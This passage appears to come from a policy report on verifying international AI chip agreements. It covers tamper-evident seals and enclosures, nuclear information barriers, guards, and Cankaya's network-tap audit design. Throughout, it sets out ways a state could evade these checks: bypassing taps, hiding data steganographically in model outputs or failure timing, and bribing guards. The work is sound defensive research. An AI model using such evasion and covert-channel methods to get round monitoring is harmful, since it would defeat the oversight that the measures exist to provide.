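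They tested only metal needles, and ten days is less than 1 per cent of an accelerator's three-year working life. Rare false alarms also add up. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If each server raised one false alarm every ten days, the Verifier would have 125 to investigate every day.

The method does suit AI servers in some ways. It needs no delicate wrapping and might work with existing cases. Radio parts costing less than $5 each gave satisfactory results, with some loss of accuracy. An engineer can also open the case for a repair and record a new baseline afterwards, which is not possible with a mesh that breaks when the case is opened. The Verifier would need to be present for both the repair and the new recording, since otherwise the Recipient could alter the chip and record the altered server as normal.

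Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a loss of integrity, because someone could have tampered with the monitor while it was off. An enclosure without a backup battery would therefore need a new inspection after every power cut. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves. In principle, the Verifier could choose a new setting for each reading, so the Recipient could not reuse an old reading.

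### A sensor on the back of the chip

AMD's Versal TR chip family, announced in November 2026, puts this kind of detection inside the package. A sensor die covers the entire back of the main die and monitors it for physical attacks. The chip will not start if someone tampers with the sensor die or removes it. AMD advertises a "cryptographic binding" between the dies but has not explained it. TechRadar suggests that the binding pairs each sensor die with one main die, which would prevent an attacker from fitting a substitute.

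The French research institute CEA-Leti presented a shield for the back of secure chips in 2017, but cost has limited the use of such designs. Versal TR could make this protection a standard product. Customers can develop their systems now using each model's ordinary counterpart, which has the same logic and connections.

AMD says that the protection applies only to specified physical attacks and that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". Nobody outside the company can test the protection properly until samples arrive. The chips are for uses such as defence, networking and finance, not for training large AI models. An AI accelerator gives off most of its heat through its back, so a sensor die there would have to let that heat through without overheating or raising false alarms.

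### How seals have fared in tests

High-technology seals are not necessarily more secure than simple ones. Anderson opens *Tamper Resistance* with Roger Johnston's maxim that the more high technology a security device uses, the less careful thought has gone into its security. Teams led by Johnston at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and Argonne, tested well over a hundred kinds of seal, including some used for nuclear safeguards. They found that a practised person could defeat all of them quickly with fairly simple tools. Johnston also argued that many of these weaknesses had cheap remedies, such as training inspectors to recognise the signs of a particular attack.

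His results do not apply directly to every design here, since most of the seals he tested were commercial products for doors, containers and cargo. But they give good reason to distrust a maker's claim that nobody can copy or reopen its seal. A Verifier should pay a separate team to try, and give that team as much time and as many spare seals as the Recipient could get.

The IAEA uses several kinds of seal to monitor nuclear material. Its traditional metal seal has a cap with random marks inside. Inspectors record the marks before using the seal and return it to headquarters after use for comparison. The agency has begun replacing this seal with a metal one that inspectors can check on site. It also uses loops of optical fibre whose ends form a random pattern of light, which inspectors photograph. Its electronic seals record when someone opens the loop.

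Someone who defeats an IAEA seal still has to get past the agency's other checks, which Ansari says include accounts of nuclear material, site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. An AI Verifier could similarly combine seals with an inventory of chips and checks on their reports.

### Fitting an enclosure to an AI accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, an enclosure with a separate processor inside. The processor would check that the accelerator's work complied with agreed rules. They think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the Verifier only wants to check past work. If the Recipient has made promises about future work, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the checks.

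The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or a whole data centre. A small enclosure leaves the Recipient fewer places to attack, but engineers have to fit it closely to each model of chip. They could design a larger one more quickly, especially if it matched the size of a standard tray or rack. However, a single breach of a large enclosure would expose many accelerators, and a single broken part could force someone to open it.

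If each accelerator has a 5 per cent chance of needing repair in a year, a sealed enclosure with *n* accelerators has a 0.95ⁿ chance of needing no repairs that year. That is 66 per cent for eight accelerators and 2.5 per cent for a rack of 72. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can keep working after a few failures. If a rack that needed 72 accelerators held 80, its chance of lasting a year without repair would rise to about 98 per cent. But the owner should expect more than 11 failures in three years, so eight spares would probably not last the accelerators' full working life.

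An enclosure must also let out the chip's heat, which for Nvidia's B200 can reach 1,200 watts. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure also contains the cooling plate, air or liquid has to carry the heat through the wall. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure, while a radio sensor monitors the foam's shape. In a liquid-cooled system, the liquid inside could stay in a closed loop and pass its heat to a separate loop at the wall.

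Power and data cables also have to pass through the enclosure wall and fit existing racks. The Recipient could tap a data cable outside the enclosure, so the FlexHEG processor would encrypt all data before it left. To avoid slowing the accelerator, the encryption hardware would ideally handle at least 800 gigabits a second.

When Petrie and Aarne published their proposal in April 2025, the enclosure still had to be developed. They estimated that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce an enclosure ready to deploy in one to three years. The team would first study how often AI servers need maintenance, then choose a combination of seals, locks and cameras and have outsiders try to defeat it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* confirms that much of this work is new, since researchers had not extensively tested existing protections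 on high-performance AI chips. Most earlier work concerned devices such as smart cards, which use far less power.

### How soon protection could be ready

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about seals than about enclosures that disable the chip. Ansari uses a different scale and does not rate seals separately.

| Protection | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari |
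|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident chips | High feasibility, 1 to 5 years | No separate rating; physical inspection is possible now |
| Chips that stop working after tampering | Medium feasibility, 1 to 5 years | No separate rating; hardware off-switches need research and development |
| FlexHEG | Medium feasibility, 2 to 5 years | Needs research and development for 1.5 to 4 years, then about 4 years to spread |

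Scher and Thiergart give a "high" rating when they know of no major technological obstacle, and a "medium" rating when fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They assume governments feel as much urgency as the United States did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

The "high" rating for tamper-evident chips also covers several measures, including video surveillance, seals, protective packaging and possibly attestation. Data centres already have cameras, but nobody has publicly shown that a sealed enclosure works on a 1,200-watt accelerator for three years. The rating is reasonable for the group as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the enclosure.

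The estimates for FlexHEG differ partly because Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to be able to add it to existing chips, while Ansari uses figures for mechanisms built into new chips, which will become widespread only once those chips replace the old ones. Ansari's ratings are also one author's reading of published work, not a survey of experts. On either view, a Verifier that needs protection next year would have to rely mainly on simple seals and inspections.

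### Whether evidence is enough

Ansari argues that AI hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, because the protection it needs depends on who might attack it. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in firmware and software, while well-funded non-state groups could carry out some physical attacks. Against both, Ansari thinks protection is good enough if cheating costs more than complying. Ansari doubts that even a state could alter thousands of chips one by one, and so considers protection against states sufficient if each attack leaves evidence for inspectors to find, as in IAEA safeguards.

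Imperfect seals work best when a violation requires many altered chips. Suppose a state can open and restore an enclosure so well that the Verifier notices only 5 per cent of openings. If the Verifier reads every seal, the chance that *k* openings all escape notice is 0.95ᵏ, which is 60 per cent for 10 openings and 0.6 per cent for 100. A state that needs only one altered chip has a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice.

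These figures assume that each opening carries a separate risk of detection. An attacker who practices on spare enclosures could make opening 100 no riskier than opening one, so the Verifier has to control the supply of enclosures and account for every broken one. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters a great deal to Ansari's argument, because a method that is cheap to repeat would remove the limit on the scale of tampering.

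Ansari's standard therefore lets the Verifier accept a chip that someone could alter, but only if restoring the seal afterwards is extremely difficult. Johnston's tests suggest that good seals, like chips that resist alteration, are hard to make.

Evidence is also useful only if somebody checks it in time. If the Verifier reads the seals every three months, the Recipient could open some enclosures just after a visit and finish a two-month training run before the next. A smuggler never lets an inspector near the chip, so a broken seal has no consequences for the smuggler. An enclosure that erases the chip's key would at least stop a smuggled chip from sending false location reports, but the buyer would still have a working processor unless the enclosure also disabled the chip. Petrie and Aarne's distinction between checking past work and guaranteeing future work is therefore more useful here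 than Ansari's ranking of attackers.

Ansari also considers states more of a threat when they compromise the supply chain than when they attack individual chips. A seal applied after the supply chain has been compromised offers no protection against that compromise.

IAEA inspectors can measure nuclear material again if the seal on its container breaks, but when a seal on an AI chip breaks, the Verifier has to fall back on tests that may miss a small edit. Retiring the chip would be safer, and if the parties agreed to this rule in advance, they could avoid arguing over the cause of every broken seal. If 1 per cent of 10,000 enclosures, each holding one H100, failed each year for any reason, replacing the 100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 million, or 1 per cent of the fleet's price. The rule would be much more expensive with large enclosures, since one broken seal on a rack of 72 H100s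 would mean replacing about $2.2 million worth of chips. The Recipient would have to surrender the retired chips, because otherwise it could break seals deliberately to free chips from monitoring.

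## Custody arrangements that rely less on testing

When testing cannot show whether the Recipient has altered a chip, the Verifier can control who gets near the chip or ensure that an alteration would be of little use to the Recipient. Since the late 1980s, specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on the similar problem of how one state can trust inspection equipment that it has to use inside another state's weapons facility.

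### The machine beside the warhead

Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads. An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead by measuring the gamma rays from the plutonium or uranium inside, but the full measurements would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Researchers therefore proposed the information barrier, a detector and computer that take the full measurements but display only "pass" or "fail".

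The host, which owns the warhead, is in the Recipient's position, and the inspector is in the Verifier's. The host has to be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that it would not also pass a fake. Alexander Glaser says in *Vintage Apple computer system* (Princeton University, 2019) that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

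Both parties can examine the machine before the inspection, but only one of them can examine it last. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, expect each party to insist on the last private inspection. They propose a procedure that avoids the dispute:

1. The parties design the machine together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
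2. The host examines several finished copies to make sure that they leak nothing.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home. The parties store any others under joint seal as spares.
4. The inspector's laboratory examines the copies it took home in any way it likes.
5. The parties test the chosen copy together in the host's facility.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

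The host gets the last look at the machine that goes near its warhead, but it has to prepare every copy without knowing which one the inspector will use. Suppose it rigs two of ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes four home. The cheat works only if the inspector uses a rigged copy and leaves the other one behind, which has a chance of

2/10 × 5/9 = 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

The chance that the inspector takes home at least one rigged copy is 1 − (6/10 × 5/9), or 67 per cent. Rigging more or fewer copies would give the host a smaller chance of success. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises any rigged copy it examines.

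The procedure fails if the host can reach the chosen copy after the draw, so the parties have to guard it until the measurement is over. That is feasible for an inspection of a few days, but a Recipient keeps its AI chips for years. MacArthur and colleagues also warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understands the practicalities well. They assume that both states want the treaty to succeed, which is optimistic when one state is under suspicion. The assumption is more plausible when the treaty is reciprocal, because the host of one inspection will be the inspector at the next.

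The joint test in step 5 would be easier for an AI Verifier than for a warhead inspector. Testing a warhead detector realistically takes several kilograms of nuclear material, which the host owns, and the inspector would struggle to hide from the host which test object is in the machine. A test job for a computer costs almost nothing, and the Verifier can choose it at the last minute.

### The UK–Norway Initiative

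Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, have tried out such methods together since 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, describes an exercise in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. Norwegian experts played inspectors from Luvania visiting a weapons site in Torland, both imaginary countries. They only had to get to know the site, try out seals and plan how to use a radiation detector there.

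The inspectors left without a suitable plan. The hosts had been told to put security first, so they withheld drawings of the building and would not say how the warhead containers were made. As a result, the inspectors could not tell whether someone could take material out by another route, how well a seal would protect a container, or whether the hosts could fool the detector. Fire and explosives rules also limited the inspectors' time in the building.

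Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that states should agree on detailed procedures and definitions before any inspection, and probably arrange several preparatory visits. They also found that access rules have to cover people and equipment, and apply to the equipment from the day it arrives until it leaves. An AI Verifier would face the same difficulty in a data centre if it did not know where all the cables ran.

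The two countries had more success with a joint information barrier. In 2009 each built a prototype to the same agreed design, and they completed a second system in 2010, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012). *The UK/Norway/VERTIC collaboration* (Hoibraten, 2011) lists VERTIC, a London-based organisation, as an independent observer. The current version of the barrier checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium exceeds a threshold. The team tested it in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014. It works in the laboratory, but the team does not yet know how to interpret a result from an unknown object at a real weapons site.

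Britain could share the whole design with Norway because the machine contained no weapons secrets. Joint design gave both countries a reason to trust the circuit boards and the software. But the electronics were ordinary commercial parts, and neither country had supervised the manufacture of the chips.

### A detector with a 1970s processor

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, tried to make the chip itself easier to trust. They found that after 30 years of research nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector, and attributed this to a lack of trust in the electronics. They built their own information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an Nvidia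 H100.

The instrument compares an object with a template, a measurement of an item that both parties accept as genuine. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy and groups them into 12 bins. If *M*ᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the object and *T*ᵢ is the count for the template, the difference between them is

χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ.

A high value means that the object does not match. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources instead of warheads, using radioactive cobalt as the genuine item and the same cobalt with a little radioactive caesium nearby as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and a threshold of 100 separated the two groups completely. With no errors in 150 measurements, the true error rate for either group could still be as high as 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to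 three minutes.

They give several reasons to trust such an old chip. It is so slow and simple that a hidden program could do little on it. Its makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat an instrument that nobody had yet thought of. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so an inspector knows exactly what the chip should contain.

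The argument from age applies only to chips that are old. A company still makes the 6502, so a state could order an altered version and put it in an old case. Kütt and Glaser suggest confirming the age of the parts or using X-rays to compare them with the known circuit. The comparison would be far easier than for an AI chip because the 6502 was made with an 8-micrometre process and its die measures only about 17 square millimetres. With pixels half a micrometre wide, the single-beam electron microscope that needs 9.4 days for one layer of an H100 would need about seven seconds for one layer of the 6502. Inspectors would also have to check the two modern circuit boards that connect the computer to the detector.

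### Guarding the chips

For AI hardware, the most direct arrangement is to watch the chips all the time. Cankaya would have the Verifier monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. The Verifier would also monitor the cables to its own equipment and the outside of the building. Sensors would listen for radio signals or sounds that might carry data out, but would send the Verifier only an alarm, to protect the Recipient's secrets. Inspectors would occasionally check other things, such as whether a sensor still worked as specified and who had made a particular device.

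Guards can deal with repairs better than a sealed enclosure can. If 5 per cent of 10,000 accelerators need repair each year, technicians will open about ten servers a week. A guard can watch each repair and make sure every part going in or out is on the register. But guards, like seals, do not protect against firmware flaws or Trojans that were already in the chip.

### Simple chips and jointly made chips

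Another possibility is to use chips simple enough to inspect, as Kütt and Glaser did, but they would be far too slow for AI work. The 6502 they used runs at about one million cycles a second, whereas an H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion times as many.

A simple chip might still monitor a fast one, but keeping up with the data can be difficult. A 100-gigabit network cable, a common size at the edge of a data centre, carries up to 12.5 billion bytes a second. If a 6502 running at 1 MHz could process one byte per cycle, the Verifier would need 12,500 of these chips for one cable. Calculating a hash takes many cycles per byte, so the real number would be much higher. A practical monitor needs a newer, faster chip, which is harder to inspect.

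Designers can limit this problem by giving the monitor very little to do. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes a monitor that only collects evidence and leaves the complicated checks to other computers, so that inspectors could physically examine its logic. His later paper cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a small "sentry" repeats the arithmetic of a larger, untrusted processor and holds back that processor's output until the answers match. The sentry's design is 3,543 lines long, short enough that engineers might prove mathematically that it is correct. They would still have to show that the finished chip matched the design.

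The parties could avoid inspecting a finished chip if both supervised its manufacture. Harack and colleagues regard this as the only known way for rivals to verify an advanced chip. Experts from each state would follow the design, fabrication and packaging, and keep some of the chips for later comparison.

Trade secrets are an obstacle here too, because TSMC would have to let a rival state's engineers watch its manufacturing processes. Britain and Norway avoided this problem by using parts that anyone could buy.

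Supervising joint manufacture might not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) summarises a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to verify chip design and fabrication. The survey found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who might hide a Trojan in a circuit bought from another company or swap a die during packaging. Joint manufacture also would not stop the Recipient from altering the chip later, but it would give a treaty partner the design files and reference chips it otherwise lacks, which would make later testing much more informative.

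### Monitoring the traffic instead of the chip

Cankaya would leave the accelerators as they are and monitor the cables between them and the outside world with network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to record trades, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices for this purpose in Frankfurt.

The tap belongs to the Verifier but handles the Recipient's secrets, so the Recipient must be able to check everything that leaves it. Cankaya makes this possible with fibre splitters, which send the same light down two fibres. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Such optical parts are the only components that both sides have to trust.

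Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in the data centre. The system would handle it as follows:

1. The question and the model's answer pass through the tap, along with all the other traffic.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each group of data packets, without interpreting what they contain.
3. The hashes go through a forwarding device that belongs to the Recipient. It converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. Splitters let the Recipient see what the tap sent, and let the Verifier's equipment see what the forwarding device passed on.
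4. The Recipient calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the original data, and the Verifier keeps only the hashes.
5. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to an audit room in the Recipient's building.
6. The Recipient supplies the original data for those hashes, with the model and settings needed to repeat the calculation.
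7. The room contains separate computers from the Recipient, the Verifier and a third party. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, runs the question through the model again and compares the answers.
8. Each set also checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
9. If all the verdicts agree, the result goes to both parties. For permitted work, it might contain nothing but the hashes.

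If the computers' outputs differ, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate. The Verifier could make its computer produce a different output on purpose, and the lack of output from the room would then give the Verifier one bit of information. Cankaya has the parties agree on an allowance for faults, which is meant to limit this leak.

The computer that each party makes for itself can be small, because it doesn't have to run the AI model. It can send the question to an ordinary commercial accelerator, without the Recipient's recorded answer, and then compare the accelerator's answer with the recorded one itself. An altered accelerator has no answer to copy, so it can produce the right one only by doing the calculation.

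The audit can cover a large share of the work because it destroys nothing. If 3,000 randomly chosen jobs all pass, the Verifier can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.1 per cent of jobs broke the rules. To get the same assurance about individual chips by imaging, the Verifier would have to destroy thousands of them.

### Data hidden in ordinary traffic

The Recipient could try to hide the results of forbidden work in traffic that looks normal. Some parts of a packet's header can take almost any value, so they could carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting these parts with random numbers that both parties help to generate, much as the parties would when choosing a sample of chips, and sending the packets on a fixed schedule.

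The AI model's answers are harder to clean. Small rounding differences can change an answer, so an auditor who tolerates them leaves the Recipient some room to choose its words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this room at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of one. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the hidden traffic could reach

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

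At that rate, the Recipient could send out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. The design therefore depends on repeating calculations exactly. Cankaya (2026) reports in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that software can do this for several kinds of Nvidia GPU without using identical hardware, provided that the Recipient records details such as how many requests the GPU processed together. The software is still a proof of concept, and he has not optimised it for speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system, which also relies on the principle that better predictions of each token leave less room for hidden data.

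The Recipient could still leak some data by pretending that a machine had failed partway through an answer and using the stopping point as a signal. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 1,000 bits a day from the same cluster. Sending out a terabyte at that rate would take millions of years, but 1,000 bits are enough for a short sentence, so a brief but valuable answer from a hidden calculation could escape.

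Cankaya would compare the declared work with what the machines could have done in the time available, to find hidden work whose results stay inside. The Verifier could also fill the machines' memory with random data and ask for pieces of it back. Correct answers would show that no hidden model remained there.

### What is left to guard

The condition of the accelerators matters much less in this design, because the Verifier no longer relies on their counters, keys or signatures. But the Verifier has to guard several other things.

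| What the Verifier needs to know | If it relies on the accelerators' reports | In Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| Are the accelerators unaltered? | It has to test, seal or guard them all | Much less important, since their reports are not evidence |
| Is the monitor unaltered? | The monitor is part of each accelerator | It has to guard the taps and the audit room |
| Can data leave by another route? | Less important | It has to guard every cable and wall |
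| Are there accelerators it doesn't know about? | It needs a complete register | It still needs a complete register |

Protecting taps instead of accelerators is a good trade for a treaty partner. Cankaya suggests that taps could surround groups of a few hundred accelerators when the accelerators only answer requests. With 250 in each group, 10,000 accelerators would form 40 groups, so the Verifier might have a few dozen taps to protect. The Verifier would also have made the taps, so it would have the design files, reference devices and measurements from before handover that it lacks for the accelerators. Testing would therefore be much more likely to settle whether someone had altered a tap. Training runs would need larger groups, or taps on much faster internal cables.

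The exchange is less useful for export controls. A smuggler will not install a tap, and the design does not help find a chip that has left the country. The exchange also works best for states that can make their own processors.

### Objections to guards and taps

Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $30 million and $3 million. Cankaya and colleagues expect the parts for a demonstration device to cost less than the engineers' time, which they estimate at a few months for a small team.

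Guards could cost more than the equipment. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes just over four full-time workers. If the Verifier had ten people on duty at a time and paid each worker $100,000 a year, it would spend about $4.2 million a year, or $12.6 million over three years. That is 4 per cent of the price of the chips. The share would be smaller in a larger data centre, because the number of guards depends more on the number of doors than on the number of chips.

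A state may also refuse to let a rival's staff into its most secret sites, and the UK–Norway exercise shows how little inspectors can do if the host withholds basic facts. Cankaya replies that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But the Verifier's computer in the audit room still processes the Recipient's AI models and customer data, and Cankaya admits that a leak of even a few bits could matter. He would isolate the room from the rest of the data centre and guard it very heavily, which is practical because the room might hold only three racks of equipment.

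Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the room unnecessary. Such a proof shows that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, one GPU took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 28 GPUs could produce 3,000 proofs a day. However, these proofs use whole numbers, whereas AI chips round fractions at every step, and nobody has shown how to reproduce that rounding efficiently inside a proof.

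Guards can be bribed or threatened. Cankaya suggests that the Recipient could insist on inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another, and the Verifier could do the same. If the Recipient had a one in ten chance of recruiting any one guard and needed all three on a shift, it would succeed one time in 1,000, as long as the guards' decisions were independent, which they might not be if all three lived for years in the Recipient's country. But any guard the Recipient tries to bribe might tell the Verifier, and a covert adversary would want to avoid that.

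The hardest objection to answer is that the taps are in the Recipient's building. The Recipient could run a hidden cable around a tap and send out any data it liked, and every audit would still pass because the tap would keep producing genuine hashes of the declared traffic. Replacing the tap with a copy that ignored some of the traffic would have the same effect, although the copy would need the original's signing key. To prevent this, Cankaya relies on guards, random inspections, and several taps from different makers that check one another.

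The Verifier could borrow the method of MacArthur and colleagues. It could bring more taps than it needed, let the Recipient examine them all, and choose at random which to install and which to take home. It could also replace an installed tap without warning and examine the old one in its own laboratory. The Recipient would object to losing a device that had handled its secrets, unless the tap stored nothing when the power was off. MacArthur and colleagues include this among their design rules for warhead detectors.

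Cankaya has not yet worked out how to install the taps securely or power them. The design also needs a device to clean the traffic, and nobody has built one in fixed circuits that would suit a treaty. Researchers have made a fast version from a programmable network switch, but the software simulation by Cankaya and colleagues handled only about 39 million bits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of a 100-gigabit cable.
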